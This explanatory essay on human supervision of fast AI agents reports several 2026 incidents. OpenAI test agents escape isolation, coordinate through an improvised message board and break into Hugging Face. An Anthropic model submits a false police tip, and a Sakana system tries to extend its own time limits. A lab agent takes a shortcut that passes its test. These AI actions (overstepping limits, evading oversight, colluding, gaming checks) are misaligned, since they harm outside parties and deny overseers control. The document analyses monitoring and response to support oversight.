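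Neither standard helps much if the operator can't follow what the system is doing. A person with ten seconds, one display and no second source of information may have formal control over a weapon but no real basis for a judgment.

### Testing agents for command

Armed forces have begun to buy AI agents for *command and control*, the work of understanding a situation and directing forces. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight.

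In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked whether they would support such a promise. They found that established tests depend on eight assumptions and that agents weaken all of them. One assumption is that the system in use is the one the testers examined. An agent that remembers earlier work can behave differently a week later even if nobody has updated it, and it may choose new tools or information sources after the test. The test results would still accurately describe the system as it was tested, but not the system in use.

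Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrow claims, for example that an agent will stay within a defined mission under defined conditions, once the methods for testing them mature. They also want test results to have expiry conditions and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For a company, this could mean retesting an agent after a month, after its tools change or after it starts a new kind of task.

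In their review, Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator present doesn't guarantee oversight, because agents are hard to understand, change over time, and pass work to one another so quickly that the operator has less time to step in. But they leave open how to test whether a person can supervise such a system. That would require experiments with people, and an agent stable enough for those people to learn when to trust it. Armed forces have promised to supervise the agents they are buying for command, but no one has yet worked out how to test that supervision.

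### How far the comparison goes

Civilian teams can easily adopt military methods that consist of written rules, but methods that depend on large numbers of trained people are much harder to adopt.

| | Armed forces | Civilian agent supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Drills | Crews rehearse known emergencies, though the Patriot crews had too little practice with false alarms | A team has to write its own drills and find time for them |
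| Threats | Planners know roughly how fast an aircraft or missile travels and can work out how ready a crew must be | Faults vary widely, and many look like ordinary work |
| Authority | Orders name one person in command and say when to call a superior | The person who started the agent may be the only one allowed to stop it |
| Staffing | Ten pilots for one drone patrol, or about 25 with commanders, staff and trainers | Five or six people for a continuous watch, or a few who share standby |
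| Cost | Governments pay for years of readiness in which no attack may come | The watch has to cost less than the harm it is likely to prevent |
| Stopping | Holding fire can cost lives | A pause usually costs only working time |

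## What changes when the system acts faster than people can respond?

Air forces can choose an alert state because they know roughly how fast a bomber flies. For agents, the comparable figure is how much they do while people are still responding. If an agent keeps acting at a steady rate, its exposure is:

exposure = action rate × latency

Suppose an agent takes two actions a minute and a supervisor stops it 35 minutes after a problem begins. The agent takes 70 actions in that time, and a hundred agents with the same fault take 7,000. If the company then cuts its response time to seven minutes but expands to 500 agents, they again take 7,000 actions before the supervisor stops them.

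Two actions a minute is a realistic rate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to company figures quoted by the forum user skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of 2.7 actions a minute for all the agents together. A person could read log entries at that pace, though the agents probably worked in much faster bursts.

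The formula understates the exposure if agents can start more agents. Suppose one agent takes two actions a minute and the number of running copies doubles every ten minutes. After 35 minutes, the copies will have taken about 300 actions, compared with 70 for a single agent. Stopping them in half the time would cut the total to about 68, less than a quarter of the original, so responding quickly matters even more when agents can multiply.

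### When nobody can undo the action

The number of actions is a poor guide to the harm. A supervisor can restore 70 edited files from a backup, but can't take back one password that an agent has posted in public. It matters more whether the latency is shorter than the time in which someone can still undo the action:

| Action | When it becomes hard to undo | With a latency of 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|
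| Edit a file that has a backup | When the backup expires, perhaps after 30 days | The supervisor restores the file |
| Pay a supplier | When the bank processes the payment, which may take seconds or a day | The supervisor may still be able to cancel it |
| Email a customer | When the customer reads it | Often too late |
| Publish a password | When somebody copies it | The team has to assume that somebody has, and change it |

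If one action in a hundred is irreversible, about 70 of the 7,000 actions cannot be undone. If those actions required approval and the supervisor examined each request, none would be taken without review, even if the response to everything else stayed as slow as before.

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Forlini that the agents had only simulated every destructive command they sent to its cloud systems. But they did copy credentials and private code, and nobody can reverse that. In an unrelated test, an Anthropic model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Android Authority's *Claude hacked three real companies* reports that the package was online for about an hour, ran on 15 systems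 and exposed a security company's credentials. Removing the package did not undo that exposure.

### A five-second pause

Financial markets had to deal with very fast automated systems long before AI agents existed. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in their joint *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

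At 14:32, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The investor had once made a sale of this size partly by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell. The program sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

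High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up holding only about 200 more. The program responded to this volume by selling faster. Between 14:41 and 14:45:27 the price of the contracts fell by more than 5 percent.

At 14:45:28 the exchange's software detected that the next trades could set off a further fall, and it stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure partly eased and more buyers came in. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

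The recovery might have come anyway, but the timing makes it likely that the pause helped. Five seconds is too short for a person to notice a problem, understand it and act. People had decided in advance when the software should step in.

The pause covered only that market. Shares in many individual companies kept falling, and traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent higher or lower than minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, which was possible only because they had records of every trade and the authority to reverse them. In June 2010, the SEC approved pauses for individual shares too. A company with an automatic pause for its agents should likewise check that the pause covers every system the agents can reach. For example, an agent blocked only from the database can still send emails.

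### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no such pause on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened at 9:30, a setting meant for the new software activated an old function on that server. The function kept sending orders to the market without registering that they had already been filled.

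While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight Capital's system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The firm lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

From 8:01 that morning, the system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error connected with the old function. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it could affect any trades, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

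Once trading began, the staff tried to diagnose the problem while the system was running. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old function then started on those servers too, and the losses grew. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident. With a rule to disconnect the system within five minutes, the firm would still have lost about $50 million, assuming the losses built up evenly. No one could have responded fast enough to keep the number of trades small. That would have required an automatic limit, such as a cap on the value of the shares the firm could hold.

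### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked at a pace people could have matched, and the first warnings came weeks beforehand. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards in order to measure the models' full ability. The agents went looking for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI gives the following sequence in its technical report on the incident:

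| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads responders to an internal service over which agents have gained administrator-level control. They take it offline |
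| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert leads responders to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders find evidence that connects the runs to the intrusion |

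The alarm worked on 27 June. Responders investigated the same day and found that agents were leaving one another messages and using an internal service to move around the network. The failure came in the next decision, when the advice was to let the run continue. OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but one plausible reason is that hacking is expected in a hacking test. The same activity on an accounting system would have looked like an attack. Supervisors of such a test need to know beforehand which behaviour falls outside it, because almost anything can seem to be part of the test.

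More information was missing by the second alert. The team that saw the messages in May and the responders in June knew about them. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. They knew that agents had taken over a service, and they had it rebuilt, but they didn't know that agents in separate tests were helping one another. Similarly, the operators on Piper Alpha knew about the pump but not the missing valve.

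The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Leaders who knew about the messages might have kept the tests off for longer. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

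OpenAI's staff didn't recognise the intrusion while it was happening. The agents gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after running their first command on a Hugging Face server. Hugging Face detected the intruders itself but didn't know whose they were. The alert on 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Without that match, it could have taken longer to connect the intrusion to OpenAI's agents.

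### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The monitoring tool raised the third alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, eight hours after the agents created it.

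OpenAI doesn't say how the responders spent those hours, but they presumably had to work out which of many tests was responsible. At the Hugging Face average of 2.7 actions a minute, agents would take about 900 actions in that time. Other work with the same family of models continued after the runs were stopped. OpenAI finished shutting that work down on 23 July, then found one more copy in use and shut it down on 29 July.

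All three alerts came on weekends, as did most of the intrusion. If the alerts had fallen on random days, the chance of this would be (2/7)³, or about 2 percent, but anyone who searches an incident for patterns will find some. OpenAI doesn't attribute its decisions to weekend staffing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruders spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

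### Pause unless it's a false alarm

OpenAI has since changed what its staff must do after a warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new arrangement, and the technical report adds some details:

1. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.
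2. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity.
3. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
4. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
5. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to a page within a short time. In August it was still only a plan.

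The fourth step is the most important change. On 27 June, the run continued after on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that the alert was false to let the run continue. It wasn't false, so they should have paused the run if the system had classed the alert as severe.

The rule also suits people who have just woken up. A responder paged at three in the morning may need the whole half-hour to recover from sleep inertia. If they are still confused after that, the rule is to pause.

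But a fast agent can do a lot in an hour. If both half-hours run their full length, agents working at the Hugging Face rate would take about 160 more actions. A hundred agents at two actions a minute would take 12,000. The database agent would delete 3,600 records, more than it deleted in the original example's 55 minutes. The hour starts only when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, so any time before that adds to the delay.

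OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Even if the team had then taken an hour to respond, it would have had plenty of time to stop them. The claim is plausible, but the company made it after studying the incident closely, and a familiar attack is easier to recognise than a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has looked for.

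A rule that staff should pause a run is different from an automatic stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in time, but OpenAI's own wording is that the teams are "expected to pause the activity", which leaves the pause to them. If most severe alerts turn out to be false, staff may become quick to declare the next one false too.

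Monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. In August, OpenAI required it for all training by trial and error and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the intrusion. It also required monitoring whenever Astra, a more capable model then in development, used tools. The Next Web adds that customers won't pay for the monitoring. OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent.

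### Seventy-two days to notice one form

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade actions such as logging in and making purchases, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

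Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable". A spam filter had caught the tip, so it never reached an investigator. Otherwise, detectives could have spent weeks looking for a person who didn't exist before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

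The agent's speed did not cause the delay. The harmful action was submitting a single form, and a person checking the test once a day could have spotted it the next morning. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case alongside others in which models submitted forms they shouldn't have or worked around restrictions. The company says the known cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the tip, but the spam filter belonged to the police, so the small impact is little evidence of how well Anthropic supervised the agent.

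A checkpoint can also fail when no one is slow to respond. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several forms by mistake because it expected one more confirmation page. A supervisor waiting to approve the last step would have had no chance to intervene. Anthropic has now cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

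Anthropic has chosen a different sequence from OpenAI's for handling attempts to escape a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for such attempts as they happen. It blocks the suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. There is therefore no exposure to actions the software recognises, and the person can investigate without hurrying.

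The drawback of blocking first is that every false alarm ends a task that was doing nothing wrong. If the software checks a million actions a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it ends about a hundred such tasks daily. That may be acceptable in a test, which the company can run again, but much less so for an agent halfway through moving customer records. This kind of software also probably wouldn't have stopped the police tip, since the model had permission to use the web and wasn't trying to escape.

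### Where the time went

People often describe these incidents as cases of machines outrunning humans. The actual delays suggest that this was true of the markets but much less true of the AI agents:

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Futures prices fall until the exchange's software pauses trading | About 4½ minutes | Speed |
| Knight's emails go unread before trading starts | Almost 90 minutes | No proper alarm |
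| Knight's system trades until it stops | About 45 minutes | Speed, made worse by a wrong diagnosis |
| OpenAI's run continues after the 27 June alert, until the next one | 8 days | Judgement |
| OpenAI receives no alert that leads it to stop the intruding agents | About 8 days | No effective alarm |
| OpenAI responders investigate on 19 July before stopping the runs | 5½ hours | Probably diagnosis |
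| Anthropic overlooks the police tip | 72 days | No alarm |

A supervisor who responded in five minutes instead of fifteen would have changed almost nothing in the last four rows. Putting more people on standby wouldn't have helped much either, because somebody responded on 27 June, and nothing would have woken anyone for the police tip.

The traditional assumption that harm develops more slowly than people respond was therefore partly right for these agents. The intruders at Hugging Face needed hours to get from one server to many, which is enough time for a person with a good alarm and a clear rule to respond. Teams shouldn't rely on that margin, though, because agents are getting faster and more capable, and the next group might need one hour instead of thirteen. The assumption already fails for actions that take effect within seconds, such as Knight's trades, so an automatic limit has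 to stop them.

### Can the next shift put things right?

In a control room, a new shift can often fix what the last one missed because the equipment is still in roughly the same state. Agents can change much more during a shift. A hundred agents that each take two actions a minute will take 96,000 actions in eight hours, and later actions may build on an early mistake.

Some effects can also outlast the run that produced them. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found and used material that earlier agents had left in a shared system. Ending the earlier runs hadn't removed it. A person who takes over after an incident therefore has to check what the agents left behind as well as what they are still doing.

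The agents may also have changed through training, which a faulty valve on an oil platform can't do. OpenAI found that the research model behind most of the intrusion had gone through part of its training while the message board existed. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't meant to touch, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. The repairs in early July fixed the service but did not change the model's habits.

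A late correction can do harm, as it did when Knight's staff removed the working software. This is another reason to pause the agents before attempting repairs.

### Can anyone read the logs in time?

Reading logs by hand is far too slow for some of these systems. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct what the intruders had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours a job that it says would usually take days.

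That approach can also fail. In the same job, the first models Hugging Face tried refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and the company had to switch to a model running on its own computers. A team that depends on AI to read its logs should test it on realistic attack records beforehand, because a refusal during an incident delays the response.

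People cannot review larger collections. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of the company's test records found three cases in which a model had gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then added a fourth, from January, which the first search of about 141,000 records had missed. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records to share with outside evaluators.

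The company then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. At one minute per record and 34 productive hours a week, one person would have needed 87 years to review them. The wider search found no further cases of similar or worse severity, which is reassuring, though it may have missed kinds of cases it wasn't designed to find.

All this reading came after the event. A company can learn from it what happened in January, but to limit the exposure it must run the same checks while the agents are working. Even then, the alert needs to contain enough information for a person to make a decision. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had read enough to know what the agents were doing, and reading faster wouldn't have changed their advice.

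### Do failures come one at a time?

People who plan staffing usually assume that problems arise separately. If a company runs 100 agents and each has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given night, the company will average one failure a night. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in one night is less than one in ten million, so one person on standby seems enough.

Now suppose that all the failures come from one shared fault, which affects every agent on one night in a hundred. The average is still one failure a night, but the company sees no failures for months and then 100 at once. At five minutes each, one supervisor would need more than eight hours to deal with them, and would have had no practice during the quiet months.

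The incidents of 2026 look more like this second case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 agents taking part in the unsanctioned activity between 7 and 13 July. The agents worked in separate test environments, but a discovery by one could spread to the others through their messages. Stopping a single agent would have left its discoveries available to the rest.

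Agents can fail in the same way without communicating. Anthropic's four incidents all took place in tests from the same outside partner. In each, a misconfiguration had left the partner's environment connected to the internet when it was supposed to be offline. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, so the same mistaken belief could cause the same harm in test after test.

This makes being able to stop many agents with one command more valuable than responding faster to each. OpenAI is developing tools that can halt every test of a given type across the company, or every test that uses a given kind of agent. With such a tool, a supervisor who finds one faulty agent at 2:10 a.m. could pause all hundred and then work out which of them have the same fault. Without it, the last agent in the queue would still be running at 10:30 a.m.

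## How could a team supervise an agent that runs for a week?

Suppose a company gives one agent a much larger job than the overnight database migration. The agent has to move 300 programs and their databases from an old cloud platform to a new one while customers keep using the programs. The numbers here are illustrative. The agent starts at 9:00 on a Monday and needs 168 hours, or one week, of running time. At two actions a minute, it takes about 20,000 actions. Most only read, copy or test something, but around 2,000 change live systems, and about 200 of those changes are permanent.

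### Three rosters

The team could watch the agent continuously all week. It could also watch from 9:00 to 18:00 every day and put two people on standby each night. Or it could run the agent only while someone is watching, from 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays (45 hours a week), and pause it the rest of the time.

If software checks the migration every 5 minutes and supervisors pause it before investigating, a supervisor at the screen can stop a detected fault within 7 minutes. Detection takes up to 5 minutes and acting takes 2, based on the times in the database example. A supervisor on standby needs up to 20 minutes, because the alert takes another minute and getting to the controls takes 12.

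| | Continuous watch | Daytime watch, standby at night | Watched hours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 or 6 | 4, with time for other work | 2 |
| Watched hours in total | 168 | 63 | 168 |
| Longest latency for a detected fault | 7 minutes | 7 minutes by day, 20 at night | 7 minutes |
| Actions in that time | 14 | 14 by day, 40 at night | 14 |
| Finish | Monday 9:00, after one week | Monday 9:00, after one week | Thursday 15:00, in the fourth week |

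Four people could keep the continuous watch for a single week if each took six hours every day. With handovers, each would work about 45 hours and have no day off, so they couldn't do it week after week. The second roster puts each of its four people on standby for three or four nights out of seven, well above Google's limit of a quarter of an engineer's time, so it also suits only a short job.

The third roster needs only two people, but it uses as many watched hours as the continuous watch, spread over about 3.7 weeks (168 ÷ 45). It also interrupts the agent 18 times, and if the supervisors spend half an hour after each break checking what has changed, the finish slips to Friday. The company then has to keep the old platform for about 18 extra days, which costs $18,000 at $1,000 a day. The arrangement still makes sense for a company where only two people understand the migration, or for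 a first run with an unfamiliar agent.

The latencies in the table apply only to faults that the checks detect. Nobody wakes the person on standby for the rest.

### What a minute of delay costs

Suppose the continuous watch costs $10,000 more than the daytime watch with standby, and that the checks detect two faults at night during the week. The watch stops each of them 13 minutes sooner, which saves 26 minutes of damage. It pays for itself if a minute of damage costs more than:

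$10,000 ÷ 26 ≈ $385

Standby is enough for a bad copy that no customer has used yet, because it costs almost nothing per minute. But a payment system that rejects every order could easily cost $2,000 a minute, in which case the watch prevents $52,000 of damage.

This calculation works poorly for permanent actions. One action in a hundred is permanent, so a 20-minute fault includes 0.4 permanent actions on average, and a 7-minute fault includes 0.14. Permanent actions still need approval beforehand.

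The team therefore doesn't have to choose one roster for the whole job. It can decide which actions the agent may take at which hours:

| Action | If it goes wrong | When the agent may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a program and test the copy | Customers notice nothing, and the agent can delete the copy | At any hour |
| Send 1 percent of visitors to the new copy | A few visitors see errors until software sends them back | At any hour, with automatic reversal and someone on standby |
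| Move the payment system | The company loses sales every minute | Only while a supervisor watches |
| Delete an old database | The loss is permanent once the backups expire | Only after a person approves it |

An agent can sometimes take a reversible action in place of a permanent one. For example, it could take the old database offline and leave a person to delete it a month later.

Narrower permissions at night can delay the finish. Nights make up 105 of the week's 168 hours, so the agent still finishes in a week if it has at least 105 hours of copying and testing that it can do in any order. If only 70 hours of the work can be done at night, the other 98 must fit into nine-hour days, and the job takes almost eleven days. That is still less than half the time it would take if the agent ran only during the 45 weekday hours.

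### Making gaps in attention tolerable

A *checkpoint* is a saved state of the system, taken after tests have passed, to which the team can return. Frequent checkpoints take time, while rare ones mean that the agent has more work to repeat after a fault. Suppose that each checkpoint takes ten minutes and that four faults during the week send the agent back to the latest one. Each return loses half an interval of work on average, so with a checkpoint every T hours:

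hours lost = (168 ÷ T) × (1 ÷ 6) + 4 × (T ÷ 2)

| Time between checkpoints | Hours lost over the job |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 |
| 4 hours | 15 |
| 12 hours | 26 |
| 24 hours | 49 |

Four hours is close to the best interval here. But the formula assumes somebody detects each fault before the next checkpoint. If nobody notices a fault for a day, six later checkpoints contain it, so the team should keep the old ones until the job is over. Returning to a checkpoint can also erase orders customers placed after it, unless the team saves those separately.

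A limit on the rate of live changes keeps the damage small while a person is on the way. If the team can repair ten bad changes before customers notice, and the person on standby takes 20 minutes to respond, the limit should be 30 changes an hour. The agent averages only 12, so the limit rarely slows its normal work, but it stops a faulty script from making a thousand changes in a minute. An undetected fault could still produce 450 changes in a 15-hour night. A second limit of 200 changes a night would reduce that total and still leave room for the 180 or so the agent would normally make.

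The agent must not be able to change these limits itself. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test that the company Sakana AI ran on a system for automating research. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A migration agent with write access to its own settings could similarly try to raise a limit of 30 changes an hour.

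Grouping similar changes makes approval less tiring. If a supervisor spends three minutes on each of the 200 permanent actions, approval takes ten hours. If the software sorts them into ten groups of 20 and each group takes ten minutes, approval takes under two hours. But a group can contain one bad change among 19 good ones, and a supervisor who opens three of the 20 at random has only a 15 percent chance of finding it. It's better for the software to compare every change with the pattern of its group and pull out any that differ for the supervisor to read individually.

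### When pausing does damage

Pausing has been the safe default for most of the agents discussed so far. In a migration it can be the wrong one. Suppose the agent moves the database that holds an online shop's orders:

1. It copies the existing orders while the shop keeps using the old database.
2. It blocks new orders for a minute and copies the last few.
3. It switches the shop's servers to the new database, one after another, and allows orders again.
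4. It takes the old database offline.

A pause during the first step does no harm, but a pause during the second stops the shop from selling anything until somebody responds. If the agent allows orders on each server as soon as it switches that server, and then stops halfway through the third step, some servers write to a different database from the others. At ten orders a minute across the shop, 20 minutes of standby latency leaves 200 orders split between the two databases, and somebody has to merge them by hand.

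Each step therefore needs its own default. During the copying, the agent can stop. Once it has blocked orders, separate software should allow them again on the old database if the switch hasn't begun within a minute or two. During the switch, that software should complete or reverse it within seconds. After the shop has taken orders on the new database for an hour, going back to the old one would lose them, so the default should be to stay on the new database and call someone.

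The supervisor therefore needs two controls. The first makes the agent stop at the nearest safe point. The second cuts off its access immediately, for cases where stopping partway through a task does less harm than letting it continue, such as when the agent is deleting the wrong records overnight. The team should also schedule dangerous steps for the daytime, right after testing that they can be reversed. If the team can't say what state a stop would leave behind during a step, the agent isn't ready to run that step unwatched.

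### AI monitors and AI first responders

The five-minute checks find only what somebody thought to measure. Some engineers now want AI agents to look for everything else. Congdon (2026), in *Agentic Monitoring*, argues that agents suit this work because they can follow every suspicious log line around the clock, investigate several possible causes at once, and read code and logs faster than people. He quotes Anthropic's engineers describing "superfans", copies of Claude that each watch a single component of a system for anything strange. The engineers still use traditional alerts but find that the superfans catch subtler problems.

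Congdon also built a prototype for watching systems just after someone changes them, when faults are most likely. One agent reads the code and writes a plan for what to monitor. Ordinary software carries out the plan, and another agent investigates anything the software flags and can call a person. He found that this gave clearer signals and cost much less than letting an agent watch freely. The design suits a week-long migration, which consists almost entirely of changes to systems.

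He reports catching faults in systems he didn't understand at all, with a precision and speed that he says would have been impossible a year earlier. This is one engineer's account of an early prototype, and he doesn't say how many faults it missed. He also concedes that a person who knows a system deeply may still find the problem first. OpenAI's agents failed some of their assignments to monitor training runs, so teams still need a person on standby.

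A monitor helps most if it is independent. If the checks miss 20 of every 100 faults, a monitor that independently catches 80 percent of faults leaves four undetected. A monitor that runs on the same model as the migration agent and reads only that agent's log may miss most of the 20.

Boris Tane goes further in *On-Call is Now Theatre*. According to Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Tane thinks agents can already do most of on-call engineers' work. He wants agents to investigate alerts, fix what they can, and page a person only for problems they can't solve, with the evidence already assembled. Tane has founded a company on this idea, so he has an interest in it. The idea is still attractive, because if nine of every ten night alerts are trivial and an agent clears them, the engineer on standby sleeps through most nights and has less reason to ignore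 the phone.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects that some teams will follow this advice and that it will often work. He worries about complex incidents that the agents can't handle but try to fix anyway. Their repairs make the incident worse, and people join only after several repairs have failed. The people then have to understand the original fault, the repairs and the agents' behaviour all at once, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein can imagine engineers having to fight the agents for control. He also doubts that better models will make this easier, because more capable agents may be harder to predict.

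This is a forecast, and he doesn't cite an incident that happened this way. The mechanism is still plausible, because people at Knight Capital made their losses worse by trying to fix a system they had misdiagnosed, and an agent could make such mistakes much faster.

It's easy to see the effect on the migration. Suppose the responder agent makes three attempts of ten minutes each before it pages anyone. The engineer's latency rises from 20 minutes to 50, and the live systems now contain the changes from three failed repairs. Some restrictions would keep most of the benefit:

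- The responder may pause the migration agent at its nearest safe point, or return to the last checkpoint if that loses no orders. It may not invent a repair.
- It pages a person as soon as it does either, so that the person wakes up while it is still gathering evidence.
- It records every action in a place that it can't edit.
- The control that cuts off the migration agent also cuts off the responder.

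The team gives up some automatic repairs this way. It can loosen the first rule for faults that the responder has fixed correctly many times during the day while a supervisor watched. The responder can also cause harm by wrongly dismissing an alert, so it should follow the rule behind OpenAI's new response times and pause unless someone can show that the alert is false.

### Being available isn't enough

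A roster determines when somebody can step in. Passi and Singh argue that stepping in works only if that person also knows what the system can and can't do, can see enough of what it is doing, and has real control over it. They think builders of agents put too much effort into stop and approve buttons, and too little into helping people understand what they are stopping or approving.

They base this partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary scientific tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the test marked it correct. The researchers discovered the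 shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

A migration could pass its checks in the same way. If the agent tests one customer account and assumes the rest behave alike, the record counts will match and the test will pass. Someone would have to look at the method to notice that the agent never tested an account that pays in another currency.

It isn't practical for supervisors to read everything the agents write either. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They recommend showing supervisors a few signals that reveal whether the work still makes sense. One researcher in the laboratory used a plot of a walking fly's left and right legs this way. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong.

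For the online shop, a similar signal might be the number of orders completed per minute on the old and new databases. The two numbers should add up to roughly the usual total for that hour. A supervisor starting a watch could check this in seconds, and so could an engineer who had just woken up, but it would not reveal every fault. The same researcher described errors that shifted every label in an analysis by one video frame and left a plot that still looked plausible.

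The laboratory's researchers examined their agents' work after each run and did not watch them continuously. The fieldwork therefore provides good evidence about how hard it is to review an agent's work, but little evidence about how many people a night shift needs. Passi and Singh list what an employer owes its supervisors, including time, training, relevant expertise and the authority to halt the agent or revoke its access. Without these, they warn, a supervisor becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had no realistic chance of preventing. The engineer on standby could easily become one if the company gives them a phone and a stop button but no time to learn the migration plan.

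### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these duties into law for *high-risk* systems. The migration agent would probably not be one. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that AI for infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it is intended as a safety component and meets further conditions. Draft examples from the European Commission treat AI that improves the service and operation of critical digital infrastructure as having no direct safety function. An agent that spent the week sifting job applications would fall under recruitment, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The company couldn't avoid that label by adding a watch. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines as saying that human involvement has "no effect" on the classification.

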